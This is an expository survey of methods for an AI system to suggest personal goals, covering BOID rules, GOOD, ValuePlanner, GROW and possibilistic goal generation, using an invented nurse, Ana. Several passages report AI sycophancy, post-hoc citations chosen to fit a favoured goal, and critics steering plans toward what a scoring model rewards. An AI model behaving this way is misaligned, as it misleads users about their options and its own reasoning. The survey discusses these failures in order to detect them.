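BOID has a component for obligations but none for values, so this example uses Ana's values in place of obligations. Broersen and colleagues don't propose this adaptation. An obligation comes from outside, and the person Ana owes it to can release her from it, whereas her dinner rule is her own. The algorithm uses only a rule's content and priority, so it runs the same way for either. But a charity with both a founding charter and a contract with a funder would need separate components for its values and its obligations.

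Suppose Ana's hospital advertises a night-shift team-lead post. She wants it, but under its rota she would be home for dinner on only two weekdays. She has made no other commitments, so the intentions component is empty.

| Kind of rule | Content | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The post is open | open |
| Belief | If she takes the post, she will miss the dinners | post ⇒ ¬dinner |
| Value | She is home for dinner on at least four weekdays | always ⇒ dinner |
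| Desire | If the post is open, she takes it | open ⇒ post |

The algorithm gives these results when desires come before values and when values come before desires.

| Stage | Desires first | Values first |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | open | open |
| Beliefs | Nothing to add, since "post" isn't in the set | Nothing to add, since "post" isn't in the set |
| First motive | The desire adds "post" | The value adds "dinner" |
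| Beliefs again | The belief adds "¬dinner" | Nothing to add |
| Second motive | "¬dinner" blocks the value | The desire adds "post" |
| Beliefs again | Nothing to add | "dinner" blocks the belief |
| Final set | open, post, ¬dinner | open, dinner, post |

When desires come first, the suggester proposes the post, and the set shows that she will miss dinner. When values come first, the suggester should reject the post, but it proposes it anyway and also concludes that she will be home for dinner.

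This happens because the conflict appears only in a consequence of the goal. When the program considers the desire, nothing in the set contradicts "post", so the program accepts the desire. The belief about the rota applies only after that, and its conclusion contradicts "dinner", so the program blocks the belief. Putting beliefs first prevents wishful thinking only for beliefs that the program can derive before it considers the goal.

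Step 4 returns to the belief rules because Broersen and colleagues say an agent should consider all the effects of an action before committing to it. In their example, taken from earlier work by Dignum and others, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and has to tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. This duty arises only once Al decides against Bob's task, but the embarrassment of telling Bob might be a reason to choose his task instead. The program therefore has to work out the consequences of each choice. When desires come first in Ana's case, it does work out that the post leads to the missed dinners, but it applies her value too late to affect the choice.

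One of their examples seems to have the same problem. An agent going to a conference already has an expensive plane ticket, wants a good hotel and ought not to spend too much. In the selfish version, the published result is that the agent has the expensive ticket and the good hotel. By the published definition, the obligation should apply too, because no rule concludes that the agent has overspent. The result should therefore also include that the agent hasn't spent too much.

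A designer can fix Ana's case by adding the reverse belief, that if she is home for dinner on four weekdays, she hasn't taken the post. If the program applies values first, it adds "dinner", then "¬post", which blocks the desire. The vacation example works because its belief already runs in this direction, from no time off to no vacation. Alternatively, the designer can enter "she can't have both the post and the dinners" as a fact among the observations, and both inferences will follow by ordinary logic. The early Prolog prototype stored only single statements and their negations, so it would still have needed the reverse rule.

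Both repairs depend on the designer noticing the conflict in advance. The consequence may be several steps away. For example, a job might require training in another city, which requires a car, which requires a loan. Each step then needs its own reverse rule or strict fact, and a designer who had worked all this out would have little need for the program to find the conflict.

Leaving values and desires unranked doesn't help either. From the original four rules, the program builds two sets. Both include the post, but only one includes the dinners. A planner with access to the rota might reject the set with the dinners as impossible. Broersen and colleagues would then have the program move on to the next best set, which here breaks Ana's value. After the repair, one set includes the post without the dinners and the other includes the dinners without the post, so a suggester could offer her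 that choice.

### Starting from the purpose

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, argue that rules of the form "if a, then b" suit an agent that reacts to what it observes, but that desires and obligations concern something the agent expects to achieve. Their extension therefore changes the direction of reasoning by giving obligations and desires the form "in order to achieve a, do b". Beliefs and intentions can take either form.

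The program starts from a purpose that the agent pursues for its own sake, such as having dinner. To have dinner, the agent needs to buy pasta, and to buy pasta, it needs to go to the supermarket. The program follows this chain until no rule extends it, then turns it into intentions, starting with the trip to the supermarket. In a later round, these intentions work as ordinary "if a, then b" rules and lead to action.

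The program tests a complete chain in two ways. Pandžić and colleagues call a chain grounded if no condition it depends on is contradicted by the agent's firm beliefs, which are those that appear in every set of beliefs the rules allow. A chain has priority if no competing rule outranks any of its steps.

They illustrate the second test with someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. In the original BOID, a designer would rank the rule "if a child is drowning, help" above "if you promised, meet your friend". The program would give the right answer, but it would contain no reason for the ranking. In the extension, the designer ranks saving a life above keeping promises, and the program selects helping the child as the means to the more important purpose. The earlier intention to have lunch drops to the lowest priority.

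This is closer to what a suggester needs. Pandžić and colleagues say the new rules serve partly to align an agent's goals with values it accepts, although they still represent those values as obligations. If its rules include purposes, a suggester can tell Ana that it left out the post because she ranks evenings with her family above extra income. She may reply that the ranking is wrong, which is a more useful correction than "I don't like this suggestion".

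The extension also deals with one kind of wishful thinking. Suppose someone wants decaf coffee and can have it only if the café has some. An older way of writing the rules, which Pandžić and colleagues take from Thomason, let the program conclude that the café had decaf because the person wanted it. The new version treats availability as a condition to check. If the agent doesn't know whether the café has decaf, it intends to have decaf if it is available. If it believes there is none, it intends not to have decaf. Ana's suggester could likewise propose that she apply for the post if she has the required leadership certificate.

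The missed dinners are a harder case, because they are neither the purpose of taking the post nor a condition for getting it. Give the program two chains for Ana:

- Evenings with her family → home for dinner on at least four weekdays
- Higher income → take the post → the post is open

Both chains are grounded. Ana believes the post is open, and because she hasn't taken it, nothing in her firm beliefs rules out the dinners. If the designer ranks family evenings above income, only the first chain has priority and the program leaves out the post. Ana's values require that result, but the program reaches it without using the rota. Under Pandžić and colleagues' definition, a higher-ranked purpose beats a lower-ranked one even if the two don't conflict, so the program would also leave out a daytime team-lead post that didn't interfere with the dinners. They presumably meant the ranking to settle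 only conflicts, but the definition doesn't check for one.

If the two purposes have equal rank, both chains survive. Ana then intends to be home for dinner and to take the post if it is open, and neither chain shows that these intentions clash. Adding "she will miss the dinners" to the second chain as a condition of taking the post doesn't let the grounding test reveal the clash, because the program compares conditions with her beliefs, and the dinner rule is a value.

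Pandžić and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the program's background knowledge already includes such incompatibilities. Someone has to enter the fact that the agent can't both have lunch and save the child. Given the equivalent fact about Ana's post and her dinners, the extension would detect the conflict, as the 2001 version would.

Pandžić and colleagues keep expected side effects separate from the chains of purposes so that an agent doesn't desire everything it expects to follow from its desires, such as the pain of a filling. Ana therefore doesn't want the missed dinners, but the program also doesn't weigh them when it decides whether she should take the post.

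A simple extra consistency check would catch the conflict. The program would take each candidate by itself, apply only the belief rules, and test whether the result contradicts a value. Starting from "open" and "post", it would derive "¬dinner", which breaks the dinner rule. The check needs to run separately, before her values can block the beliefs.

### What the rules can explain and what they leave out

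A program of this kind can show exactly how it reached a result. Once the designer has repaired Ana's rules, the suggester can explain that it dropped the post because of the rota in the advertisement and her statement of 3 March about dinners. If the rota is out of date and the post now involves one night a week, she can correct that fact and run the program again. The components are also separate, and Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre stress that a designer can rebuild one without changing the others, as long as it still gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

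The explanation covers only the steps the program took, not why the designer wrote those rules or chose that order. If a staffing agency earned a fee for every night post it filled, it could rank desires first, and each step in the explanation would still be correct. To notice this, Ana would have to know that another order was possible and would have led to a different suggestion. A suggester could run both orders and show her where the results differ.

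A single order is also a crude measure of how much things matter to someone. In the 2001 version, every rule in one component outranks every rule in the next, so either all of Ana's values outrank all her desires or none do, even though her dinner rule is firm and her rule against borrowing may have exceptions. The 2022 version lets designers rank particular obligations separately. But Wassel and Thomason observe in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals* that one ranking still has to combine the strength of a feeling, the value of the outcome and the risk involved, and that it may be an oversimplification to suppose these fit together so neatly. The rules also can't represent the confidence levels in Ana's record, so a value she stated once in passing has the same force as one she has confirmed several times.

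These systems are also poor at compromise. Wassel and Thomason describe a dieter who is equally drawn to cheesecake and to keeping to the diet. A low-calorie dessert would be a sensible compromise, but no rule has it as a conclusion, so the program produces only two sets, one with the cheesecake and one with the diet. Wassel and Thomason leave this problem open and suggest that it may require fundamental changes to the logic. Ana might happily share the team-lead post with a colleague and work two nights a week, but the program can't propose this unless a rule mentions job-sharing.

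Designers can supply alternatives in advance. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) write rules with a ranked list of acceptable outcomes. On Saturday, for example, Alice would like to visit John, or failing that her parents, or failing that watch a film at home. If John is away or the law forbids the visit, she moves to the second option. Ana's list might be the night post, then a daytime mentoring role, then a specialist certificate. If we again treat her values as obligations, and add a rule that the dinner limit forbids the night post, the program would move on to the mentoring role instead of returning nothing, but only if someone had already thought of that role and put it on the list. Governatori and colleagues report that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

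Rules can produce goals that nobody wrote out individually. Wassel and Thomason use rule templates with blanks, so a rule such as "Ana wants any open nursing post that pays more than her present one" would cover posts that didn't exist when the designer wrote it. They also show how a desire can produce further goals. A traveller who has forgotten his toothpaste wants to brush his teeth at bedtime. Because brushing requires toothpaste, the program derives a goal of getting some. When the plan fails because he doesn't know where to buy toothpaste, the program derives a desire to find a drugstore, and he recognises the opportunity when he later walks past one. A suggester could find opportunities for Ana in the same way, by keeping a list of what her earlier plans lacked and checking new vacancies against it.

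But each of these derived goals comes from a template or from a known requirement of something the agent already wanted. Wassel and Thomason doubt that people usually choose a career or a life partner this way, and those are the choices where someone might most want a suggestion. The paid walking group for cardiac patients would suit Ana's desires and not interfere with her weekday dinners. But no rule in her set mentions walking groups, so the program wouldn't propose one under any order of priorities.

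## Generating candidate goals with language models

A language model can propose the walking group that was missing from Ana's rules, because the text it learned from describes a huge range of jobs, hobbies and careers. It can propose useless goals just as easily, so designers often divide the work among several calls, each a separate request to a model with its own instructions. One call proposes goals, and another criticises them or removes the weak ones. The agent replies to the remaining goals, and the next round of proposals takes the reply into account.

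In an invented round for Ana, the proposer suggests evening agency shifts, a wound-care certificate and the walking group. The critic removes the shifts because they break her dinner limit. Ana says she never wants to sit another exam, so in the next round the proposer drops the certificate and suggests mentoring new nurses as another way to gain recognition.

### Keeping several rival lists of goals

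*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GOOD that works out what users want by talking to them. It builds on assistance games, which are mathematical models of a machine helping a person whose goal it can't observe. Earlier models of this kind usually assume one fixed goal from a known set, but GOOD lets users add and change goals. For example, someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy.

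1. **Propose.** A model reads the conversation and the current lists of goals, then writes a few new lists of up to eight items each. They can include things the user hasn't mentioned but might want. This call can't delete anything.
2. **Remove.** A second call deletes lists that have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive. It can't merge lists, and it always keeps a placeholder that stands for "something else".
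3. **Rank.** A third call compares the lists two at a time and picks the one that better represents what the user wants. It can also answer that both are equally likely or equally unlikely.
4. **Act or ask.** The system acts on the lists it is confident about and asks about the others. The user's answer starts the next round.

An outright win adds 2 points to a list's wins, W, and an outright loss adds 2 to its losses, L. A tie adds 1 to both lists' wins if both seem likely, or to both lists' losses if neither does. The score is

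(W + 1) / (W + L + 2)

and GOOD accepts a list once its score reaches 0.85 and the uncertainty in that estimate is low enough. Three straight wins give 7/8, or 0.875, which passes. Two give 5/6, or 0.83, which doesn't. After a single outright loss, a list needs eight wins to pass. A simpler version of GOOD skips the scoring and asks the model to name the most likely list.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions with five possible answers each. In the first test, the candidates were four rewordings of every answer, so the correct answer was always among them. In the second, a model wrote ten candidates from the question, so the correct answer might be missing.

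| Method | Correct answer guaranteed among the candidates | Model writes the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Compare candidates in pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Ask for the most likely candidate | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Ask for a probability for each candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answer the question directly | Not tested | 37% |

Comparing pairs always picked the right answer when it was among the candidates, but did no better than the other methods when the model had to generate the candidates, probably because the right answer was often missing. This is a reason to improve the range of goals a suggester generates before refining how it ranks them.

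In the main trials, GOOD acted as a grocery shopper, a household robot and a programmer, while another model played the users from written profiles. One profile describes Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and likes light lemon cakes. The model playing her had instructions not to reveal her preferences too quickly. Human graders gave the grocery carts 75% with pairwise ranking and 77% with the simpler version, compared with 65% for a system that read the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. For the robot's actions, the corresponding scores were 63%, 62% and 44%.

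Most of the other scores came from a model acting as judge. Ma and colleagues defend this by reporting that the model's scores correlate with the human scores at 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot, but three pairs of averages, one for each system, are enough to reproduce each figure. In both settings, human and model judges also disagreed about which version of GOOD held better conversations, although the differences were small.

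Zoe's profile specifies what she wants before the conversation starts, so these trials test how well GOOD infers an existing goal. Ana has no goal yet, so there may be no right answer about which list better represents what she wants. A suggester could keep the rival lists and let her compare them herself. Her wish for more income might appear in one list as a need for money and in another as a wish for the hospital to value her work. Seeing both could help her decide which is closer to what she wants.

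### Revising a plan to increase its value gain

GOOD's critic mostly deletes. In ValuePlanner, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, the critic sends a plan back with objections. ValuePlanner controls a character in a simulated home who has no instructions and has to decide what to do. It uses seven values adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: bodily security, secure surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment, which means getting more out of everyday activities. Each character has a weight, w, for each value, and ValuePlanner tries to maximise the total gain

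ΔV = Σ wᵢΔVᵢ

where ΔVᵢ is the change in value i.

A generator writes a sequence of subgoals, each describing a result, such as a cup full of water, but not the steps to reach it. A critic checks whether a different plan would gain more and whether this one misses an opportunity or wastes effort. The generator has to address every objection in its next version. After four rounds, a conventional planning program looks for actions that achieve each subgoal. If it finds none, another call to the language model revises the plan. The same call also reviews the remaining subgoals after each success.

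Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other designs in ten scenarios: five characters, each with two starting conditions. One of the four, based on an earlier system called D2A, writes three plans and has an evaluator pick the one with the highest expected gain.

| How the system forms its plan | Value gain | Match with the character's values | Types of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
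| Chooses one subgoal at a time | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Writes one plan and follows it | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| Writes one plan and repairs it when a step fails | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Writes three plans and picks the best (D2A) | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| Revises one plan after criticism (ValuePlanner) | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

Picking the best of three plans barely improved on writing one. Criticism seemed to help much more. ValuePlanner's gain was 12.42 with no critic, 14.61 after two rounds of criticism and 17.08 after four. Reviewing the plan during execution didn't raise the gain, which was 18.30 without that step. These differences are uncertain because results varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 7.15 for the full system.

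ValuePlanner gained 43% more than D2A's method, but its match with the character's priorities wasn't clearly better. To measure the match, a model inferred the order of the character's values from its actions and compared that with the real order. One possible reason for the result is that the gain adds up over the steps, so a plan that does more can score more, and the critic is instructed to look for missed opportunities. A critic like this could easily suggest several times more activity than fits in Ana's 12 free hours.

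The generator, the critic and the scoring model also used the same definitions of the seven values, so the critic may partly have steered plans towards what the scoring model rated highly. Zhang and colleagues checked the scores against the judgements of 13 people who compared pairs of plans, and report a strong correlation.

Maximising value gain lets a large enough gain in one value make up for a loss in another, so Zhang and colleagues' values behave like desires rather than limits. Their critic's instructions allow a temporary drop in one value for a much larger gain in another with more weight. Suppose Ana's income has a weight of 0.4 and her evenings with her family 0.6, and a model estimates that agency shifts would change them by +6 and −2. The total is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the critic would rank the shifts above any goal with a lower total, although her dinner limit rules them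 out. Giving her evenings more weight wouldn't fix this, because a large enough rise in income would still outweigh them.

A suggester can still use this kind of criticism to improve how well a goal serves Ana's desires, as long as a separate test enforces her limits. The suggester would also lack ValuePlanner's planning program. That program catches impossible subgoals because the simulation defines every possible action, and nobody has a comparable description of Ana's life.

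### Asking for a value before shaping a goal

*GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a coaching chatbot of the same name for university students. After some questions about the student's background and personality, the chatbot asks what matters to her in each of four areas: work or study, relationships, personal growth or health, and leisure. She rates from 1 to 7 how closely her actions match each answer. The chatbot then asks which area she wants to work on and helps her turn an intention into a goal that is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The student supplies the goal and, with no separate critic, decides for herself whether it seems realistic. She can revise it at later check-ins.

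In the published sample conversation, a student called Miya wants to succeed in her studies and get good grades, and rates her actions 3 out of 7. She also wants to make time for the people close to her. When the chatbot asks what to work on, she chooses stress relief and decides to play her guitar for ten minutes a day because it calms her down. This may be a good goal, but it doesn't obviously advance either of the values in the excerpt. The chatbot's instructions call for a goal "tied to their value" but include no step that checks the connection. Asking about values first makes a connection easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

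Shah and colleagues tested the chatbot GROW with 30 undergraduates for a week, and 87% of them rated it somewhat or very helpful for their goals. The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether the students would have done as well with a notebook. It also didn't measure whether their goals fitted the values they had named. The students had to use GROW for the first four days. After that, 11 continued daily, 11 used it less often and eight stopped. Some stopped because they had exams and others because they felt they had achieved their goals, so stopping doesn't always mean the chatbot was unhelpful.

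GROW mostly helps students shape goals they already have in mind. This leaves the choice with the student, but it is less useful to someone like the Tempo participant who didn't know what their goal was and wanted alternatives.

### One user's comparison of eight tools

In April 2026, someone with a doctorate in philosophy published an informal comparison of eight AI tools and set-ups. They spent about ten minutes summarising five life goals, added a document about their circumstances, and asked each tool to suggest improvements to the goals themselves. They then scored the answers from −5 to +5, mainly for insight.

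Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1 with the user's normal settings and 2 with an added instruction to act as a gifted teacher of wisdom. With that instruction, it suggested an entirely new activity based on a line about the user having inherited the rights to their father's books. It also made six closing suggestions, two of which were additional goals. The user said they would probably have listed these goals themselves if they had spent longer on the summary.

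This is encouraging, but it is one person's account, and the user knew which tool had written each answer and did all the scoring. Goals the user would have listed anyway are closer to successful inferences than to new suggestions. The idea about the books is a better example of a suggestion. People can easily feel that a plausible goal was theirs all along, as Tempo's participants sometimes did with flattering descriptions.

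The results also depended heavily on the combination of model and prompt. The user gave two versions of Claude a long script for a reflective companion. Sonnet 4.5 followed the script and scored −2. Sonnet 4.6 criticised the script as self-contradictory but agreed to play the character, and scored 4, the highest in the comparison. A prompt tuned on one version may therefore not work on the next.

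### How poor suggestions show

These invented examples show what each kind of failure might look like in Ana's case and how a designer could look for it.

| Failure | What the model proposes to Ana | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same popular goals for everyone | Save three months' pay, exercise three times a week and learn a new skill | Give the model records from very different people and count the goals they share |
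| Goals that restate the prompt | Earn more and spend more time outdoors | Remove everything already in her record and see what is left |
| Inferences from one remark | Take a course on setting boundaries, because she said "I couldn't say no" | Delete the remark and run the model again |
| Flattering ambitions | Become director of nursing, since she is a natural leader | Look for evidence of the talent in her record |
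| Reasons written after the choice | Learn Portuguese, because it would bring her recognition | Ask for reasons for a goal drawn at random and compare how convincing they are |

Uniformity across users is hard to notice from one person's results. GOOD removes lists that repeat each other, but only within one user's conversation, and Zhang and colleagues count the types of action within a single run. A suggester could do well on both measures and still give every user the same varied list. Zhang and colleagues also ran a more useful comparison, giving two characters the same starting condition but different values. The pleasure-loving character chose leisure, and the one who cared about stewardship cleaned.

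GROW shows how a prompt can push people towards the same goals. If a student needs examples, its instructions suggest sleep, stress relief, friendships and study rhythm. These are sensible examples, but a student who has no particular goal in mind may just pick one. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how often that happened. Some overlap is reasonable, since saving three months' pay would help many people. Checking whether a goal changes when the relevant part of the person's record changes is more informative than measuring overlap. If the model suggests outdoor exercise to Ana whether or not she wants time outdoors, her record had little effect on the suggestion.

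A model may restate the goals it was given because it is too careful. In the 2026 comparison, the user later tried three stronger models and scored them 1, 2 and 3, mainly because they kept to the given goals and suggested ways to achieve them. A designer can ask for goals that go beyond the record, but this makes unsupported guesses more likely.

Two of the eight set-ups had that problem. An app told the user that they were pursuing too many goals, without asking whether the goals had anything in common. Sonnet 4.5, following its script, described the goals as a defence against grief and recommended six months without setting any. The user later discussed this answer with Claude, which replied that nothing could count against such a diagnosis because any objection would look like more defensiveness. The suggestion about the father's books also came from a single line, but the user could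 consider the new activity and turn it down without accepting a theory about their character.

Models can also fail to recover from a bad guess. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made confident assumptions early in a conversation and then stuck to them. Keeping rival lists gives the system an alternative to return to. If one of Ana's lists is based on the guess that she has trouble refusing people, another could be based on the guess that the ward was short of staff and the problem has passed.

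Flattering suggestions are a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users regardless of merit. A participant in the GROW trial complained, "It always agrees with me", and wished it asked more questions. In the 2026 comparison, when the user asked for improvements, a spiritual guidance app replied that the goals were already well aligned with their passions and strengths. Two people's experiences can't show how common the problem is.

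A critic may share the proposer's sycophancy, particularly if both calls use the same model. One way to check is to run the critic twice, telling it once that Ana loves a candidate and once that she is unsure. Her enthusiasm is relevant to whether she should adopt the goal, but it shouldn't change the critic's estimate of how much a walking group would advance her desires. Telling the critic to be harsh doesn't solve the problem, since the two answers with negative scores in the comparison were both critical.

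### Requiring each candidate to cite the record

Many of these faults are easier to see if the proposer has to show which parts of the record it used. Suppose each entry in Ana's record has a label: D1 for higher income within nursing, D2 for time outdoors, D3 for recognition, V1 for her dinner limit, V2 for her rule against borrowing and O1 for last winter's overtime shifts. The proposer's instructions could read:

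> Propose up to six goals that Ana might adopt for the coming year. She has 12 free hours a week. Return fewer if you can't find six that fit.
>
> 1. Describe each goal as a result Ana could achieve by a specific date.
> 2. Cite each desire the goal advances and explain how. Rewording the desire doesn't count as an explanation.
> 3. Cite every value the goal affects, including any it might violate. Give the number of weekday dinners she would have at home and any money she would need to borrow.
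> 4. State the assumption that, if false, would be most likely to make the goal fail, and explain how Ana could check it.
> 5. Don't use entries Ana has rejected, and don't base a goal on O1 alone.
> 6. Don't assume Ana has talents, feelings or motives that aren't in the record.
> 7. Include at least two goals that Ana hasn't mentioned, and make them differ in more than wording.

A reply might include these candidates.

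| Candidate goal | Desires it advances | Values it touches | Assumption, and how to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead a paid Saturday walking group for cardiac patients by September | D1, through a small fee; D2, through the walks; D3, if the hospital runs the group | V1: five dinners at home. V2: no borrowing | The hospital pays group leaders; ask the cardiac rehabilitation team |
| Become a mentor for newly qualified nurses by October | D3, through a formal role; D1, if the role carries extra pay | V1: five dinners at home. V2: no borrowing | Mentors meet new nurses during the day; ask the ward manager |

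The critic then compares each citation with the record and removes candidates that cite a missing entry or only restate a desire. It returns the others with specific objections, as ValuePlanner's critic does. If Ana says she wants her Saturdays free, the designer should add this to her record as well as to the next prompt. Otherwise, the proposer may suggest the Saturday group again in a new conversation.

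A program can confirm that D2 exists and that Ana stated it on 3 March, but the citation doesn't show whether D2 led the model to propose the walking group. The model may have produced a common suggestion for nurses and then found an entry to support it. Asking for the citation before the goal doesn't settle this, because the model can still choose a citation to suit a goal it was already likely to propose. The problem gets worse if a model has learned to favour certain conclusions.

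Deleting D2 and running the proposer again gives better evidence. The designer needs several runs with and without D2, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the walking group appears in nine runs out of ten with D2 and three out of ten without it. D2 probably affects how often the model proposes the group, though something else accounts for the three proposals made without it. Even a clear difference would show only that the model used that part of Ana's record, not that the group is a good goal for her.

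The explanation beside a citation can also be wrong. The walking group may pay too little to matter, and leading anxious patients around a park may not be what Ana means by time outdoors. Even a correct citation doesn't help if the entry it cites is mistaken. If Ana's entry says she wants recognition but she really wants her supervisor to apologise, the mentoring role could satisfy every instruction and still not help her.

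The proposer also chooses which assumption to report. In the first row, it reports the one about pay, which Ana can check with a phone call, but omits the assumption that a nurse who looks after patients all week also wants to do so on Saturdays. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the omission, because every entry the model cites is real.

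## Testing candidates for consistency

A candidate goal can be based on real entries in Ana's record and still be impossible to achieve alongside her other plans. A suggester can check for such problems with four tests.

1. Can Ana achieve the goal together with her other goals, given what she believes about the world?
2. Does she have enough time, money and other resources for all of them?
3. Would pursuing the goal break one of her values?
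4. Does the goal advance at least one of her desires?

A goal can pass any three of these tests and fail the other. Going to bed earlier would contradict nothing, cost nothing and keep Ana home for dinner, but it advances none of her recorded desires. Separate tests also let the suggester explain why it dropped a goal. If Ana doesn't have time for a goal this year, she may have time next year, but waiting won't help if the goal breaks one of her values.

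The test for progress needs a minimum rating, such as 0.3 on at least one desire. A language model can usually find some way a goal might bring a little recognition, so nearly every goal would pass if any rating above zero counted.

### Ana's four candidates

Suppose four candidates remain after the critic's objections: the night-shift team-lead post, a wound-care course that nurses complete through supervised practice with no exam, an unpaid walking group that meets on Saturdays, and an online leadership certificate. The suggester's owner sells the certificate, and Ana would pay for it from her savings.

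| Candidate | Income (weight 0.4) | Time outdoors (0.3) | Recognition (0.3) | Score | Free hours a week | Weekday dinners at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-lead post | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | None, since it replaces her present job | 2 |
| Wound-care course | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 8 | 4 |
| Walking group | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 4 | 5 |
| Certificate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 6 | 5 |

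The post scores highest but breaks Ana's dinner rule, so the suggester removes it. The course scores next highest, but Ana has 12 free hours and could take on more than one goal, so the suggester also has to compare sets of goals. Three candidates make only seven sets, and even the roughly one million sets that twenty would make are few enough for a computer to check.

| Set | Hours | Sum of scores | Score if no desire can exceed 1 |
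|---|---|---|---|
| Course and walking group | 12 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Certificate and walking group | 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Course and certificate | 14 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| All three | 18 | 1.33 | 0.97 |

The course and the walking group fill her 12 hours exactly and score highest among the sets that fit.

Adding scores is risky, though, because a total can exceed 1, which is supposed to mean that the desire is fully satisfied. The course and the group together rate 1.1 for recognition. The excess doesn't matter here, but it would if Ana had 14 free hours. The sum would then favour the course and the certificate, which together rate 1.3 for income and 1.5 for recognition but give her no time outdoors. Capping each desire's total at 1 puts the course and the group back on top. The cap is still crude, since a second qualification may add very little even when the total is below 1.

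A set of goals can also break a value that each goal respects on its own. The course takes up Wednesday evenings, leaving four dinners at home. If the walking group met on Thursday evenings, it would also leave four on its own, but the course and the group together would leave three. The suggester therefore has to run the value test again on every set.

The designer next checks how far the result depends on the estimates. If 0.1 of the weight moves from income to time outdoors, the course and the walking group tie at 0.45 each, so a small change in the weights can change which single goal Ana sees first. It can't change the best pair, because the course does at least as well as the certificate on all three desires. Pairing the course with the group therefore never scores lower than pairing the certificate with the group, whatever the weights are.

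The estimate of hours matters more. If the course takes nine hours a week instead of eight, Ana no longer has time for both it and the walking group, and the best pair becomes the group and the owner's certificate. The suggester should tell Ana that its recommendation depends on that one hour, and she can ask someone who has taken the course how many hours a week it took.

### Desires that clash with beliefs

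Many clashes between goals depend on facts about the world. "Attend the Wednesday class" and "sing in the Wednesday choir" are logically consistent. They clash only because Ana believes both start at seven, on opposite sides of town.

In *Belief-goal relationships in possibilistic goal generation* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2010), a paper on artificial agents, a rational agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, but the agent need not believe that it will achieve them. Ana can aim to become a mentor even if she doubts that the hospital will choose her, but not if she believes it has abolished the role.

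Since people hold beliefs more or less firmly, the method uses possibility theory, which gives each statement a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (nothing counts against it). These numbers aren't probabilities. If Ana knows nothing about whether the hospital pays its mentors, "it does" and "it doesn't" both have a possibility of 1. The possibility of a statement φ is

Π(φ) = 1 − B(¬φ)

where B(¬φ) is how firmly the agent believes that φ is false. When several beliefs lead to a conclusion, the agent holds the conclusion only as firmly as the weakest of them.

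Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's *Syntactic Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2014) gives an algorithm for choosing goals in this way and applies it to an example in which a conference in Prague has accepted a paper by a Dr. Gent. His co-author had promised to present it but now says he can't go, and Dr. Gent believes him to degree 0.75. Dr. Gent has also heard a rumour that every hotel is full, which he believes to degree 0.2.

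Three rules produce his desires. If the conference accepts the paper, he wants to pay the registration fee. If the conference accepts the paper and his co-author is unavailable, he wants to present it himself. If he wants to present it, he wants a plane ticket and a hotel room. Each desire is as strong as the weakest belief or desire that gives rise to it.

| Desire | Strength | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
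| Pay the registration fee | 1 | 1 |
| Present the paper in Prague | 0.75 | 1 |
| Have a plane ticket and a hotel room | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The algorithm looks for the strongest desires among the most possible ones and elects only one goal, paying the fee. The rumour about the hotels doesn't affect this result, because the travel desires are already weaker than the desire to register. Dr. Gent therefore pays the conference fee without having the goal of attending. He may be right to wait, since his co-author often changes his mind, but a suggester that returned only the strongest desire would leave out most of what Ana could usefully consider.

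Another drawback for a suggester is that the method puts possibility before strength of desire, so a slight doubt can disqualify something the agent badly wants. Suppose Ana's desire to take the course has strength 0.9, but she believes to degree 0.1 a rumour that the college has cancelled it. Her desire to tidy the shed has strength 0.1, and nothing prevents her from doing so. By the published definition, her goal should be to tidy the shed.

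The definition also considers each desire by itself. If Ana wants the class and the choir equally, each has a possibility of 1, and the algorithm elects both even if she is certain that she can't attend both. The remedy is to calculate the possibility of the whole set:

Π(class and choir) = 1 − B(not both) = 1 − 1 = 0

A suggester can use this number as a test and rank sets by their scores. It might reject any set whose possibility is below 0.5 and mention the doubt about any set between 0.5 and 1. The calculation is feasible, since da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi show that with m recorded beliefs and n desires, the number of logical checks needed to choose goals grows no faster than m²n.

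### Goals that conflict only in some circumstances

Two goals may be compatible in most weeks and clash in a few. Software engineers face the same problem when they write down what a system should do. *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* (Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump should be off when a sensor detects methane, to avoid an explosion, and on when the water is high, to avoid a flood. The controller can meet both goals except when there is methane and the water is high.

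A boundary condition is a circumstance that is possible in the setting but makes the goals jointly impossible. If the engineer drops any one of the goals, the others must become achievable again. The condition also can't just restate that the goals fail.

Most pairs of goals clash in some imaginable circumstance, so engineers need to know which conflicts are likely. They usually estimate this from data or expert opinion. When they have neither, Degiovanni and colleagues propose using a program that counts the sequences of k steps allowed by the known facts and calculates what share of them reach the conflict.

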